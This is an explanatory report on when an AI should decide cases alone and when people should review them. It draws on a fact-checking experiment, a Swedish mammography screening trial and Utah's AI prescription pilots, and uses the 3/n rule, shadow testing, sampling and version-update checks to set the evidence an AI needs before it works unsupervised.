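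*V*(*x*) < max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each. The table gives their estimated accuracy at four values of *x*.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | AI alone is right | People who see the estimate are right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

The participants did worse than the AI when the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, mainly because of the overconfidence described earlier. They did better than the AI when the estimate was between those values. Overall they got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% GPT-4o would have scored alone, because these large differences nearly cancelled out.

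The measurement also shows whether people should see the AI's exact estimate. If precise estimates make people careless, it might be better to blur them, for instance by showing 50% for statements that the AI rates at 40% or 60%. Blurring helps only if people are more accurate when shown 50% than they are on average when shown 40% and 60%. The researchers found no sign of this anywhere on the scale, so people who decide should see the full estimate.

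An organisation can measure *V*(*x*) without testing every possible arrangement. It shows staff the AI's estimates for a while, records how often the staff are right at each level of the estimate, and calculates how the other arrangements would perform. The permit office would also have to count the clerk's time. If a wrong decision costs 200 and the clerk's time costs 12 per case, a case should go to the clerk only where a clerk who sees the estimate is right at least six percentage points (12 / 200) more often than the AI.

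### Five arrangements compared

In September 2024, Agarwal and colleagues tested their calculations with new participants, who provided 80,000 judgements. Each person judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. In two of these, the AI decided the statements it was confident about. The times in the table are averages over all statements, counting those the AI decided as zero.

| Who decides | What people are told | Correct | Human time per statement |
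|---|---|---|---|
| AI if confident, otherwise people | The AI's estimate | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI if confident, otherwise people | That 57% of the remaining statements are true | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| People | A rough version of the estimate, with three possible values | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| People | The AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People | That 65% of all statements are true | 68.9% | 48 seconds |

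The best arrangement was more accurate than either people alone (68.9%) or the AI alone (73.3%), which few of the joint teams in earlier sections managed. It also took less than half the time people needed to decide every case themselves.

When the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance. The remaining estimates were near the middle, which gave people little information. When people had to decide every case, seeing the estimates raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points. An organisation that isn't allowed to automate decisions therefore has good reason to show staff the estimates, and three levels seem to be enough.

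Compared with the AI alone, the division without any shared estimate prevented about 14 mistakes per 1,000 statements. It took 16 seconds of human time per statement, or about 19 minutes for each mistake prevented, so it is worth using if preventing a mistake is worth more than 19 minutes of someone's time. Showing the estimate as well took four more seconds per statement, partly because people then decided more of the statements. Even if the extra 0.2 points are real, that is about 33 minutes for each further mistake prevented.

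The researchers also calculated that a statistical formula combining every participant's answer with the AI's estimate would be 75.3% accurate, so there was little left to gain from closer teamwork.

All five results were within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions from the first stage. The largest miss was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements the AI was sure about were also slightly easier for people. Predictions based on data from people working without the AI would have been less accurate. They would have put accuracy at 61% for people who saw the lowest of the three rough estimates and 74% for those who saw the highest, but these groups actually scored 73% and 78%. An organisation that plans to show staff the AI's estimates should therefore collect its data from staff who can see them.

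The participants were members of the public, and professional fact-checkers might have added more. An office that groups cases only by the AI's estimate can't separate the clerk's street stalls from the historic buildings unless it measures *V*(*x*) for each kind. The researchers estimate that people would add much less to GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, than to the older GPT-4o, as a later section explains.

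### One radiologist or two?

The largest test of dividing cases is a Swedish breast screening trial, Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI), which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest.

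The first four rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
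|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, with almost the same number of needless recalls. At the British prices quoted earlier, £25.11 for a human reading and £5.91 for the AI, this would save about £17 per woman in reading costs.

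The benefit to patients is less certain. Cancers that appear between screenings, which screening should have prevented or caught, were 12% less common with AI, but the true figure could range from 35% less common to 18% more common. The result met the trial's standard, which allowed an increase of up to 20%.

Going by the rates, screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the two years after it. So most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared before the next screening. Many were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, so finding them early may well help, but some might never have needed treatment.

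Besides dividing the work, the AI in this trial gave radiologists information about the scans. They could see every scan's risk score, and for scans that scored 8 or more, they could also turn on marks around suspicious spots after reading the scan unaided. Removing a second reading can't by itself find more cancers, so the gain probably came from the scores and marks. By contrast, Hernström and colleagues report increases of only 4–5% in two earlier studies that used AI differently. In one of these, by Dembrower and colleagues, radiologists made their first readings without access to the AI's results, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* points out. The studies also used different software, which may explain part of the difference.

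This seems to conflict with the fact-checking experiment, where the AI's estimates added almost nothing to the division of work. One possible reason is that radiologists can examine the spot marked on a scan, but fact-checkers can't tell from "57% likely to be true" what to look up. An organisation that passes uncertain cases to staff might therefore do better to show them where the AI detected a problem than to show them its confidence level.

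### Separate roles or teamwork?

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard University and Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue in an editorial in the journal *Radiology* that AI and radiologists should usually have separate roles. According to RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, they think that radiologists who work closely with AI can't tell when to trust it and when to trust themselves. They propose three arrangements:

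- The AI goes first. It gathers the relevant history from a patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The doctor goes first. The radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- The cases are divided. The AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others, and the two share the rest.

A hospital could change arrangements over the course of a day, for instance by letting the AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and the doctor go first when teaching trainees. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to test these arrangements in pilot programmes and publish the results.

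*Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from a radiology laboratory at Northwestern University, takes the opposing view that medicine needs AI "teammates" rather than AI doctors, though it does not respond to the editorial directly. It mainly argues that the connections between a system's parts matter more than the quality of each part. In a study it cites, a team of AI agents made up of the best performer at each subtask diagnosed 67.7% of cases correctly, while a team of weaker but better-connected agents got 77.4%. This is a fair warning that information can get lost at every handover when work is divided. But the study combined only AI systems, so it doesn't show that a doctor should see the AI's diagnosis.

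Some of the commentary's other evidence supports separate roles. It describes a 2024 study in which skilled clinicians gave up correct judgements when the AI disagreed, which is a reason not to show them the AI's answer. Its best examples of teamwork are programs that write up notes while the doctor talks to the patient, which also divides the roles, much like Rajpurkar and Topol's second arrangement.

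The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. According to the commentary, AI can work alone on simple, low-risk, high-volume tasks, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, and Rajpurkar and Topol would still have people and AI share some cases. They differ mainly on complicated, high-stakes diagnoses, for which the commentary recommends close collaboration. The trials with GPT-4 described earlier suggest that the value of such collaboration depends on how the doctor gets the AI's advice.

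### What does dividing the cases cost?

When the AI takes the easy cases, people are left with the hard ones. In the fact-checking experiment, people hadn't become worse at the job, but they were right on about 64% of the statements the AI left to them, compared with 68.9% when they judged all the statements without help. A manager who sees the same drop among permit clerks should compare their accuracy with their past results on similar applications before blaming them.

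Hard cases also take clerks longer. If the clerk's time on a difficult permit costs 24 instead of 12, passing the permit to the clerk costs 36 in total, and the AI should decide whenever its confidence is above 82%, rather than 88%. An office that ignores this will send its clerks too many cases.

Dividing the cases also changes how often people find anything. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*, an interim analysis of the Swedish trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report that radiologists found one cancer for every 14 scans that scored 10. They found only six cancers among the 30,464 scans that scored 7 or less, or about one in 5,000. People miss more when what they are looking for is rare, so a radiologist who reads only low-scoring scans will find it much harder to stay alert than one who reads the high-scoring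 ones.

A health service might therefore ask whether anyone should read the low-scoring scans. At £25.11 per reading, each of those six cancers cost about £127,000 to find. If a year of healthy life is worth £20,000, as British authorities assume, the readings were worth their cost only if finding each cancer at that point gained more than six such years on average. But MASAI can't show what would happen if nobody read these scans, because at least one radiologist read every scan in the trial.

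People also get less practice when cases go to the AI. In the Swedish trial, only radiologists with more than two years of experience could read scans alone, and a hospital that will need such radiologists in ten years has to give trainees scans to practise on. Easy cases are useful because they teach trainees what normal looks like. Rajpurkar and Topol suggest letting doctors go first during teaching, which would preserve some of that practice but save less time.

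The most serious drawback is that nobody sees the mistakes the AI makes when it is confident. In the best division of the permit office's cases, the clerk takes only the 500 street stalls. The office would then make about 300 mistakes a year, 10 by the clerk and 290 by the AI. No clerk would have looked at the AI's mistakes, of which 110 would be on historic buildings and 180 in the 9,000 cases where it is confident.

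A better AI doesn't necessarily reduce such mistakes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the software version used in the Swedish trial with a newer one. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening and the newer one to 93.5%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Some of those cancers weren't visible on the earlier scan, so no reader could have found them. Still, anyone who tested the software only on cancers that radiologists caught would have seen an improvement without learning that the newer version did no better on cancers that appeared between screenings.

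The permit office can look for confident mistakes by sending the clerk a random 5% of the applications that the AI would otherwise decide alone. It should mix them in with the clerk's other work and leave out the AI's answer, because people look less carefully when they know that the AI is sure. This would cost 450 × 12 = 5,400 a year, and the sample would contain about nine of the AI's mistakes. The checks would also keep the clerk in practice on ordinary applications and provide the records needed for learning to defer, including the clerk's decisions on cases that the current rule leaves to the AI.

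## How much evidence should an AI need before it decides alone?

If an AI decides cases alone, people see few of its mistakes. An organisation therefore needs good evidence of the AI's ability beforehand, but often has only a benchmark score.

A benchmark score alone isn't enough evidence. As explained in the first section, the benchmark's cases may differ from the organisation's own, and an AI with a good average can still do badly on some types of case. Rare, severe errors also barely affect the score. An AI that makes a disastrous mistake once in 2,000 cases has a 61% chance of completing a 1,000-question test without making one. If it does make one, its score drops by 0.1 percentage points.

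Since around the start of 2026, the startup Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions in a Utah pilot covering 190 common drugs, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Company data in *Prescription Refills by AI* show that the AI chose the same treatment plan as physicians in 99.2% of 500 urgent care cases. But treating the new problems that bring patients to urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, which requires the AI to notice when a drug someone already takes no longer suits them.

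### The 3/n rule

If an AI errs in a share *e* of cases, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting *n* cases right in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. At an error rate of 1%, its chance of getting 300 right is 0.99^300, or about 5%. So an AI that gets all 300 cases right either errs in less than 1% of cases or has been unusually lucky. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

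If an AI handles *n* cases without an error, that supports an upper limit of about 3/*n* on its error rate. It takes 300 error-free cases to support a limit of 1%, and 3,000 to support 0.1%. Each error raises the number of cases needed.

| Errors found | Limit on the error rate | Cases needed for 1% | Cases needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 475 | 4,750 |
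| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/*n* | 1,050 | 10,500 |

Doctronic's 99.2% agreement rate in urgent care means four disagreements in 500 cases. At 95% confidence, that supports an upper limit of about 1.8% on the true disagreement rate. The true rate may be well below this limit. But 95% confidence doesn't mean a 95% chance that the AI is good enough, so an organisation with strong reasons to distrust an AI should still be somewhat suspicious after a test with no errors.

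### How the error cost sets the number

When an error costs 200, the permit office should prefer the AI to the clerk if the AI errs in fewer than 11.95% of cases. About 25 test cases without an error would show this. But an AI that errs in 4% of cases will probably make a few errors in any useful test, so the office has to allow for them. If it tests 100 cases and accepts up to six errors, an AI with a 4% error rate will pass about nine times in ten, while one with an error rate of 11.95% or more will pass less than 5% of the time.

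The last column of the table shows how many cases give an AI with a 4% error rate roughly the same 90% chance of passing.

| Cost of an error | Break-even error rate | Clean cases needed | Cases needed if the AI errs in 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.95% | 25 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 6.6% | 45 | 650 |
| 20,000 | 6.06% | 50 | 1,000 |

Higher stakes require more cases because the break-even rate falls towards the clerk's 6%. The rate never falls below 6%, so the number of cases needed levels off at about 1,000.

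Ruling out rare, serious mistakes takes far more cases. Suppose the AI might sometimes approve a building without a fire exit, which clerks never do. Apart from such mistakes, the AI saves the office 15.90 per case when an ordinary error costs 200. If one serious mistake costs *S*, the saving disappears once these mistakes happen in more than 15.90/*S* of cases. To rule that out, the office needs about 3 × *S*/15.90 cases without a serious mistake. That is about 3,800 cases if a serious mistake costs 20,000, and 189,000 if it costs 1 million. At 10,000 applications a year, collecting 189,000 cases would take almost 19 years. The office would do better to have someone check the fire exits before every approval.

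### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/*n* rule assumes that someone notices every error. If reviewers notice only a share *d* of them, the upper limit on the error rate rises to 3/(*n* × *d*). If a clerk catches half of the AI's errors, for example, 300 cases with no detected errors give a limit of 2% instead of 1%.

The cases also have to be independent. Suppose 300 café applications come from 30 chains, each of which sent in ten nearly identical forms. If the AI always gets a chain's ten forms all right or all wrong, the office has really tested 30 cases, and the limit is 10%. When the forms are only partly alike, a common approximation for the effective number of cases is

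*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between errors within a group. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 applications count as about 55, and the limit is 5.5%. In an extreme case, such as the AI described earlier that has a 4% chance each year of getting everything wrong, even 10,000 clean cases from a good year reveal almost nothing about the fault.

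A clean record overall may also include very few cases of an important kind. If 5% of applications concern historic buildings, a random sample of 300 will contain about 15. Even with no errors, 15 cases support an upper limit of no better than 20% on the error rate for that kind. The office can test more applications for historic buildings, then weight each kind's results by its share of the office's actual work to estimate the overall error rate.

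A good test score is weaker evidence when it is the best of many attempts. Suppose a supplier tests 20 versions of an AI on 300 cases each, and every version has a true error rate of 1%. There is a 63% chance that at least one version gets a perfect score. The supplier should therefore test the chosen version again on new cases, and the buyer should ask how many versions failed.

### From past cases to sampling

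Organisations usually collect evidence in steps, starting with those that put nobody at risk.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | Errors on thousands of cases, including rare kinds | Recent changes, and whether the AI saw the answers in training |
| Shadow testing | Errors on today's cases, with their missing pages and bad scans | The effects of the AI's decisions on people |
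| Review before release | Visible errors, before they do harm | Convincing errors that the reviewer accepts |
| Review afterwards | Complaints, appeals and side effects | Harm that is slow to appear or that nobody reports |
| Sampling | Lasting changes in common errors | Most rare errors |

The office's past cases show what happened after it approved a permit, but not whether the businesses it refused would have caused trouble. An AI that would have approved some of the refused applications might be right, but the office can't tell from its files.

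Shadow testing has the same gap, but it finds errors in current work with the least effort. If the clerk's and the AI's errors are independent, a senior colleague who reviewed only their 952 disagreements a year would find 376 of the AI's 400 mistakes. The colleague would miss the other 24 because the clerk made the same mistakes, and would miss more if the clerk and the AI tended to err on the same cases.

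Review before release is the first step in which a person sees the AI's answer while deciding, so the person's agreement with it can be misleading. Bara points out that people check AI output less carefully because it looks polished. The office can measure errors rather than agreement by having clerks decide some applications before they see the AI's answer.

When people review all or a sample of the AI's decisions afterwards, the decisions have already taken effect, so these methods suit only decisions that people can still correct. A reviewer who reads a 10% sample has a one in ten chance of seeing any given mistake.

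### Utah's acne pilot

On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health, a New York company, began using AI in Utah to issue first prescriptions for acne. Adults photograph their faces in an app and answer questions about their health. The AI can prescribe only drugs applied to the skin. Sunil (2026) reports in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* that the pilot covers mild to moderate acne and that doctors take the severe or complex cases.

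The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes some state rules for a company for twelve months, without endorsing its technology. The company has to follow the safety protocol in its own proposal and can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. It may share de-identified patient records with outside auditors the state has vetted.

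ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) quotes the company's description of three stages:

- For the first 100 patients, over at least four weeks, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
- For up to 500 patients, over at least eight weeks, the AI issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week.
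- From then on, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a doctor.

If doctors found no errors, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on the error rate at 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. But the company can move to the next stage with 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, as long as there are no serious adverse events and the state approves in writing. At 95% agreement, there would be five disagreements in 100 cases, which gives a limit of about 10%, or 25 in 500, which gives about 7%.

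The ban on serious adverse events does require a clean record, but the first 100 patients provide little evidence about the AI's own safety, because two doctors approved every prescription. If the 500 patients include those 100, the AI prescribes directly for 400, which supports a limit of 0.75%. According to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Zaid Fadul, the company's chief medical adviser, describes the second stage as covering about the next 500 patients, which would make the limit 0.6%.

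For ordinary mistakes with topical acne drugs, these numbers are probably good enough for the AI to decide alone. A patient with the wrong cream may get irritated skin and lose a few weeks, but can stop using it at any time. If such a mistake costs a patient the equivalent of $100, a 10% error rate costs an average of $10 per patient, which is probably less than the price of a dermatologist visit.

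There are too few patients to rule out rare, serious harm. If a serious reaction costs $100,000, a 0.75% rate of such reactions would cost an average of $750 per patient. Patients are safer mainly because the list of drugs is short and relatively little of a topical drug usually enters the bloodstream. There are exceptions, such as retinoids, which doctors generally avoid prescribing during pregnancy. The company can use invented patients to test how the AI handles these exceptions, instead of waiting for enough real ones.

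Fadul also says that the company tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If none of them had errors, they would support an upper limit of 0.03% on the error rate, but KSL's report doesn't give the rate for these cases. Live use adds evidence about treatment results, though eight weeks is a short period because acne drugs often take up to three months to work.

Utah's prescription-renewal pilot sets a separate threshold for each class of drug, so good results with a common class can't hide bad results with a rarer one. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class, and later about 10% of all renewals, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. If they find no errors in those 250, that supports an upper limit of 1.2% on the error rate for that class. This limit is loose for some of the drugs, such as those for diabetes and high blood pressure, which can do far more damage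 than an acne cream.

In an April 2026 letter, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the renewal pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, according to the state's reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state included some board members in planning the acne pilot.

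Sunil reports that Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts want AI prescribers to meet standards comparable to those for doctors. The acne pilot can't fully test this, because it has no comparison group of patients whom doctors treat from the start. The first stage could at least measure how often the two reviewing doctors agree with each other. If they agree in only 90% of cases, 95% agreement with the AI is a demanding target.

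### What waiting costs

Testing protects people from a bad AI but delays the benefits of a good one. In the permit office, the clerk makes about 50 mistakes a month and the AI would make about 33, so every month of shadow testing leaves about 17 more applicants with a wrong decision. If an error costs 2,000, each month of testing also costs the office about 43,000.

The first few test cases are usually worth much more than the rest. The AI in the earlier example has an 80% chance of erring in 4% of cases and a 20% chance of erring in 20%. If each error costs 2,000 and the office knows nothing more, it should keep its clerk. But the office could run a shadow test on 50 applications, just over a day's work, and adopt the AI if the test finds no more than five mistakes. The AI would pass 98.6% of the time if its error rate is 4%, and 4.8% of the time if its error rate is 20%. On average, the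 test saves the office about 380,000 a year.

An AI that passes has about a 99% chance of being the better one. Testing it on another 4,950 applications before using it would cost the office about 238,000 on average, mostly from mistakes the AI would have avoided. Even if the extra testing removed all remaining doubt, it would save only about 32,000 a year and take more than seven years to recover its cost. The office could instead start using the AI and keep checking its decisions, which would reveal within weeks if its error rate were 20%.

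This calculation assumes that there are only two possible error rates and that no disaster is irreversible. The risk of an irreversible disaster would justify longer testing. Bara also warns that organisations under pressure to deliver are most resistant to checking when the AI seems to be working well, so they can use the drawbacks of delay as an excuse to skip tests altogether.

Some evidence takes years to collect. The Swedish breast screening trial enrolled its last women in December 2022, and the results on cancers that appear between screenings came out in 2026. A health service that waited for these results would have had two radiologists read every scan until then, while AI-supported screening was finding more cancers.

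Utah's acne pilot avoids much of this drawback because patients in the first two stages still get treatment. The main drawback left is the extra time doctors spend. Zach Boyd, who directs the state's AI policy office, cites a shortage of health workers, long waits and high prices as reasons to explore AI in health care. If some patients would otherwise get no treatment, comparing the AI only with a doctor underestimates its benefit.

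### Trials and gradual handover

A controlled trial assigns cases to the AI or to people at random, so that neither side gets the easier ones, and then compares the results. The permit office would need about 1,860 applications in each group, or four and a half months' worth in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 4% for the AI and 6% for the clerk. The clerk's group would have about 37 more wrong decisions than the AI's, which is half as many extra mistakes as if the clerk had decided every application in that time.

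A shadow test can detect the same difference with about half as many applications, because the clerk and the AI both decide each one. But in the trial the AI's decisions take effect, so the trial can show whether applicants appeal more often or start leaving out information that the AI doesn't check.

A gradual handover limits the possible damage at each stage. Suppose the office wants to risk no more than about six serious mistakes in the next stage. After 100 cases without one, the upper limit on the serious mistake rate is 3%, so the AI can decide 200 more. If those also contain no serious mistakes, the total is 300 and the upper limit falls to 1%, so the AI can decide another 600. The total triples each time, from 100 to 300, 900, 2,700 and 8,100, so four successful stages bring it to most of a year's applications. The office has to wait long enough between stages for serious mistakes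 to come to light.

The two methods work well together. At each stage, the office can choose the AI's cases at random and leave the rest to clerks, so that it always has a fair comparison. It can also move cases to the AI faster as the results improve. This makes the results harder to analyse, because the later cases may differ from the earlier ones.

The office should decide in advance what would make it stop, but a rule that tolerates no bad outcomes can reject a good AI. If one acne patient in 1,000 has a serious event whether an AI or a doctor prescribes the drugs, there is a 33% chance of at least one such event among 400 patients. A better rule would be to pause after a serious event, find out whether the prescription caused it, and compare the rate with the rate among doctors' patients.

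## How should the assignment change as models and people change?

In the fact-checking experiment, the best arrangement let GPT-4o judge the statements it was confident about and left the rest, nearly half, to people. In August 2026 Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the same arrangements would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that could also search the web.

| Expected share of correct answers | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
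|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything after seeing the AI's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best mix of the two | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still check about one statement in seven, but they would improve accuracy very little. The best mix of people and AI beats full automation by 0.4 percentage points with Sol, compared with 2.3 points with GPT-4o. People prevent one mistake for every 35 statements they check with Sol, and one for every 20 with GPT-4o.

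The change is larger for an organisation that has people make every decision. With GPT-4o, having people decide everything was slightly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. With Sol, it is 3.4 points less accurate, although people get more answers right than before.

The researchers didn't need new participants for this because the original experiment had already measured *V*(*x*), how often people are right after seeing an estimate *x*. In their model, a new AI changes how often each estimate comes up but not *V*(*x*). They therefore ran Sol on 5,000 statements, calibrated its estimates, and assigned each statement to people or the AI, whichever is more often right at that estimate.

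The calculation assumes that people do equally well after seeing "50%" whichever model it comes from, which is doubtful here. GPT-4o had no internet access, so when it was unsure, a participant could often settle the question with a quick search. When Sol is unsure, it has already searched, so the statement is probably hard for people too. If so, people would add even less than 0.4 points. The researchers also checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the answer key was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of them.

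### Four kinds of change

A new model version is the easiest change to notice, because the supplier usually announces it. But a supplier can also alter a service without telling anyone, the organisation's cases can change, and its people can tire, learn or lose skill.

To catch unannounced changes, the permit office can give its AI the same 200 old applications every week, which costs 20, and compare the answers. Some models give very stable results. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran several Gemini models three times each on the same task, with randomness turned down, and each model's accuracy typically varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. If an AI is normally that stable, a sudden shift in its answers suggests that the supplier has changed something.

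Repeating an old test won't reveal a change in the mix of cases. The AI in the earlier example errs on 2% of simple applications and 20% of complicated ones. If a new building law raises the share of complicated applications from one in ten to three in ten, the AI's overall error rate rises from 3.8% to 7.4%. At an error cost of 2,000, that is above the break-even rate of 6.6%, so clerks should now decide all the applications, or at least the complicated ones. The office can calculate this from its old results, except for types of application the AI has never handled, such as the first ones for drone deliveries. Clerks should decide those until the office has tested the AI on them.

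### How much is an old record worth?

Suppose the office accepts an error rate of at most 2%. Its old model made 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and the new version has made 6 in its first 200. Pooling the two gives 16 errors in 1,200 cases, or 1.3%, so the new version passes. But its own error rate so far is 3%, which the old model's much longer record hides.

A compromise is to count each old case as only a fraction *w* of a new one:

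estimated error rate = (*w* × old errors + new errors) / (*w* × old cases + new cases)

If an old case counts a tenth as much as a new one, the estimate is (1 + 6) / (100 + 200) = 2.3%, and the new version fails. It passes only if an old case counts at least a fifth as much as a new one.

The office can base this fraction on how far error rates have moved in earlier updates. Suppose they typically move by about one percentage point. The old record's estimate of the new version's error rate then has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000 from sampling error, plus 0.01² from the change between versions. A sample of about 90 new cases would have the same variance, so *w* is about 0.09. A longer record hardly helps, because with these figures even a million old cases are worth no more than 99 new ones.

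Failing this test doesn't prove that the new version is too inaccurate. A model that errs in exactly 2% of cases has about a 21% chance of making six or more errors in 200, so the office should test more cases before it decides.

The office can often run the old applications through the new version instead of discounting the old results. Rerunning all 1,000 costs only 100. The office then needs to discount only the evidence it can't reproduce, such as how applicants responded to the old model's decisions.

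*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, which in effect gives the old record no weight. When a supplier releases a new version, the organisation suspends the affected AI agent until it passes a new validation. If an error costs 2,000, each week of suspension would cost the permit office about 10,000, because clerks cost more and make more mistakes than the agent. The office can avoid most of this cost by testing the new version while the old one keeps working, if the supplier keeps both available.

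Some regulators let companies clear changes to an AI system in advance. In the United States, a maker of medical AI can submit a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test them and what risks they bring. Once the agency authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning while in use.

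The permit office can set the test and the error limit before the next version of a general-purpose model comes out, even though it can't predict what its supplier will change. Setting them in advance makes it harder for anyone to adjust the standard to suit the result.

### Better on average, wrong in new places

A new version of a model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. Sheng and Lu (2026) call these cases negative flips in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, which studied updates of small models with publicly available weights. On one set of 500 programming tasks, each of five updates caused the model to fail between 17 and 40 tasks that the older version had solved.

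Yu and colleagues found the same in a different task, judging how well a text answers a search query. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 raised agreement with human judges from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of queries. But across two sets, the newer version misjudged 5.7% of the cases the older one had judged correctly.

Some updates lowered average agreement. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one set of instructions, but raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another that used a detailed marking scheme. An organisation therefore has to test a new model with its own instructions, and may have to rewrite them.

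In 2019 Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed why negative flips matter when people work with an AI. People learn where the AI tends to fail and override it there, so an update that moves the errors elsewhere can make the team less accurate even if the AI has improved. Bansal and colleagues measured an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right.

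Suppose an update to the permit AI fixes 250 of its 400 yearly mistakes but introduces 150 new ones, leaving 300. The clerks who review its decisions catch 80% of the familiar mistakes but only 20% of the new ones, which occur in cases where the AI used to be reliable. The number of mistakes that get past the clerks nearly doubles, from 80 a year to 150 (30 familiar and 120 new).

The clerks may not adjust to an update on their own. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research in which users often kept trusting an AI after an update had made it worse. It also cites evidence that telling users about an update can help repair trust after a failure. The permit office could go further and show the clerks the negative flips it finds by rerunning old applications.

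Sheng and Lu also tested whether a system could predict negative flips and send those cases back to the old version. The new model's confidence predicted flips best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics, while comparing the two versions' probabilities helped more often on harder mathematics and programming. No signal worked best for every update, and all the signals require access to a model's internal calculations, which commercial suppliers rarely give.

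A simpler method is to run both versions and send the cases where they disagree to a clerk. In the example, they would disagree in 400 cases a year, and the new version would be wrong in 150 of them. A clerk who errs in 6% of cases would get 24 wrong. This would prevent 126 mistakes for 4,800 in clerk time, or about 38 each, though the clerk may find these cases harder than average.

### Slow promotion, fast demotion

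Bara's framework sets rules for moving a task between its four tiers, which range from a person working with AI support (Tier 1) to an AI working alone within limits (Tier 4). Promotion takes at least three planning cycles from Tier 1 to Tier 2, five from Tier 2 to Tier 3, and eight from Tier 3 to Tier 4. The error rate must also stay below a threshold, with no critical errors, and the team must be able to do the checks the next tier requires.

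Demotion is immediate after a critical error, after two cycles in a row above the error threshold, or when the team no longer has time for the checks. Any team member can trigger it without approval. Bara intends this asymmetry to counter the temptation to hand over too much too early. Bara describes the numbers as estimates that still need testing.

With two-week cycles, moving from Tier 1 to Tier 4 takes at least 32 weeks. If the supplier released a new version every six months, a team that started again with each one would never reach Tier 4.

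Cycles are also units of time, so the same number of cycles can provide very different amounts of evidence. The software team in Bara's invented example writes five tests per cycle, so eight cycles give it 40 results. The permit office decides about 385 applications in one cycle. At that volume, the ban on critical errors becomes very strict. If clerks and the AI both make a critical error in one decision in 2,000, the AI has a 79% chance of making at least one in eight cycles and missing its promotion, despite being as safe as the clerks.

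The cost of slow promotion depends on the step. At an error cost of 2,000, the office loses about 33,000 for every cycle in which clerks decide with the AI's support instead of reviewing the AI's decisions. The move to review is therefore worth hurrying, and Bara's rules make it the shortest step. Going from full review to the AI alone matters much less, because it saves only 0.48 per case at an error cost of 200 and would cost more than it saves at 2,000.

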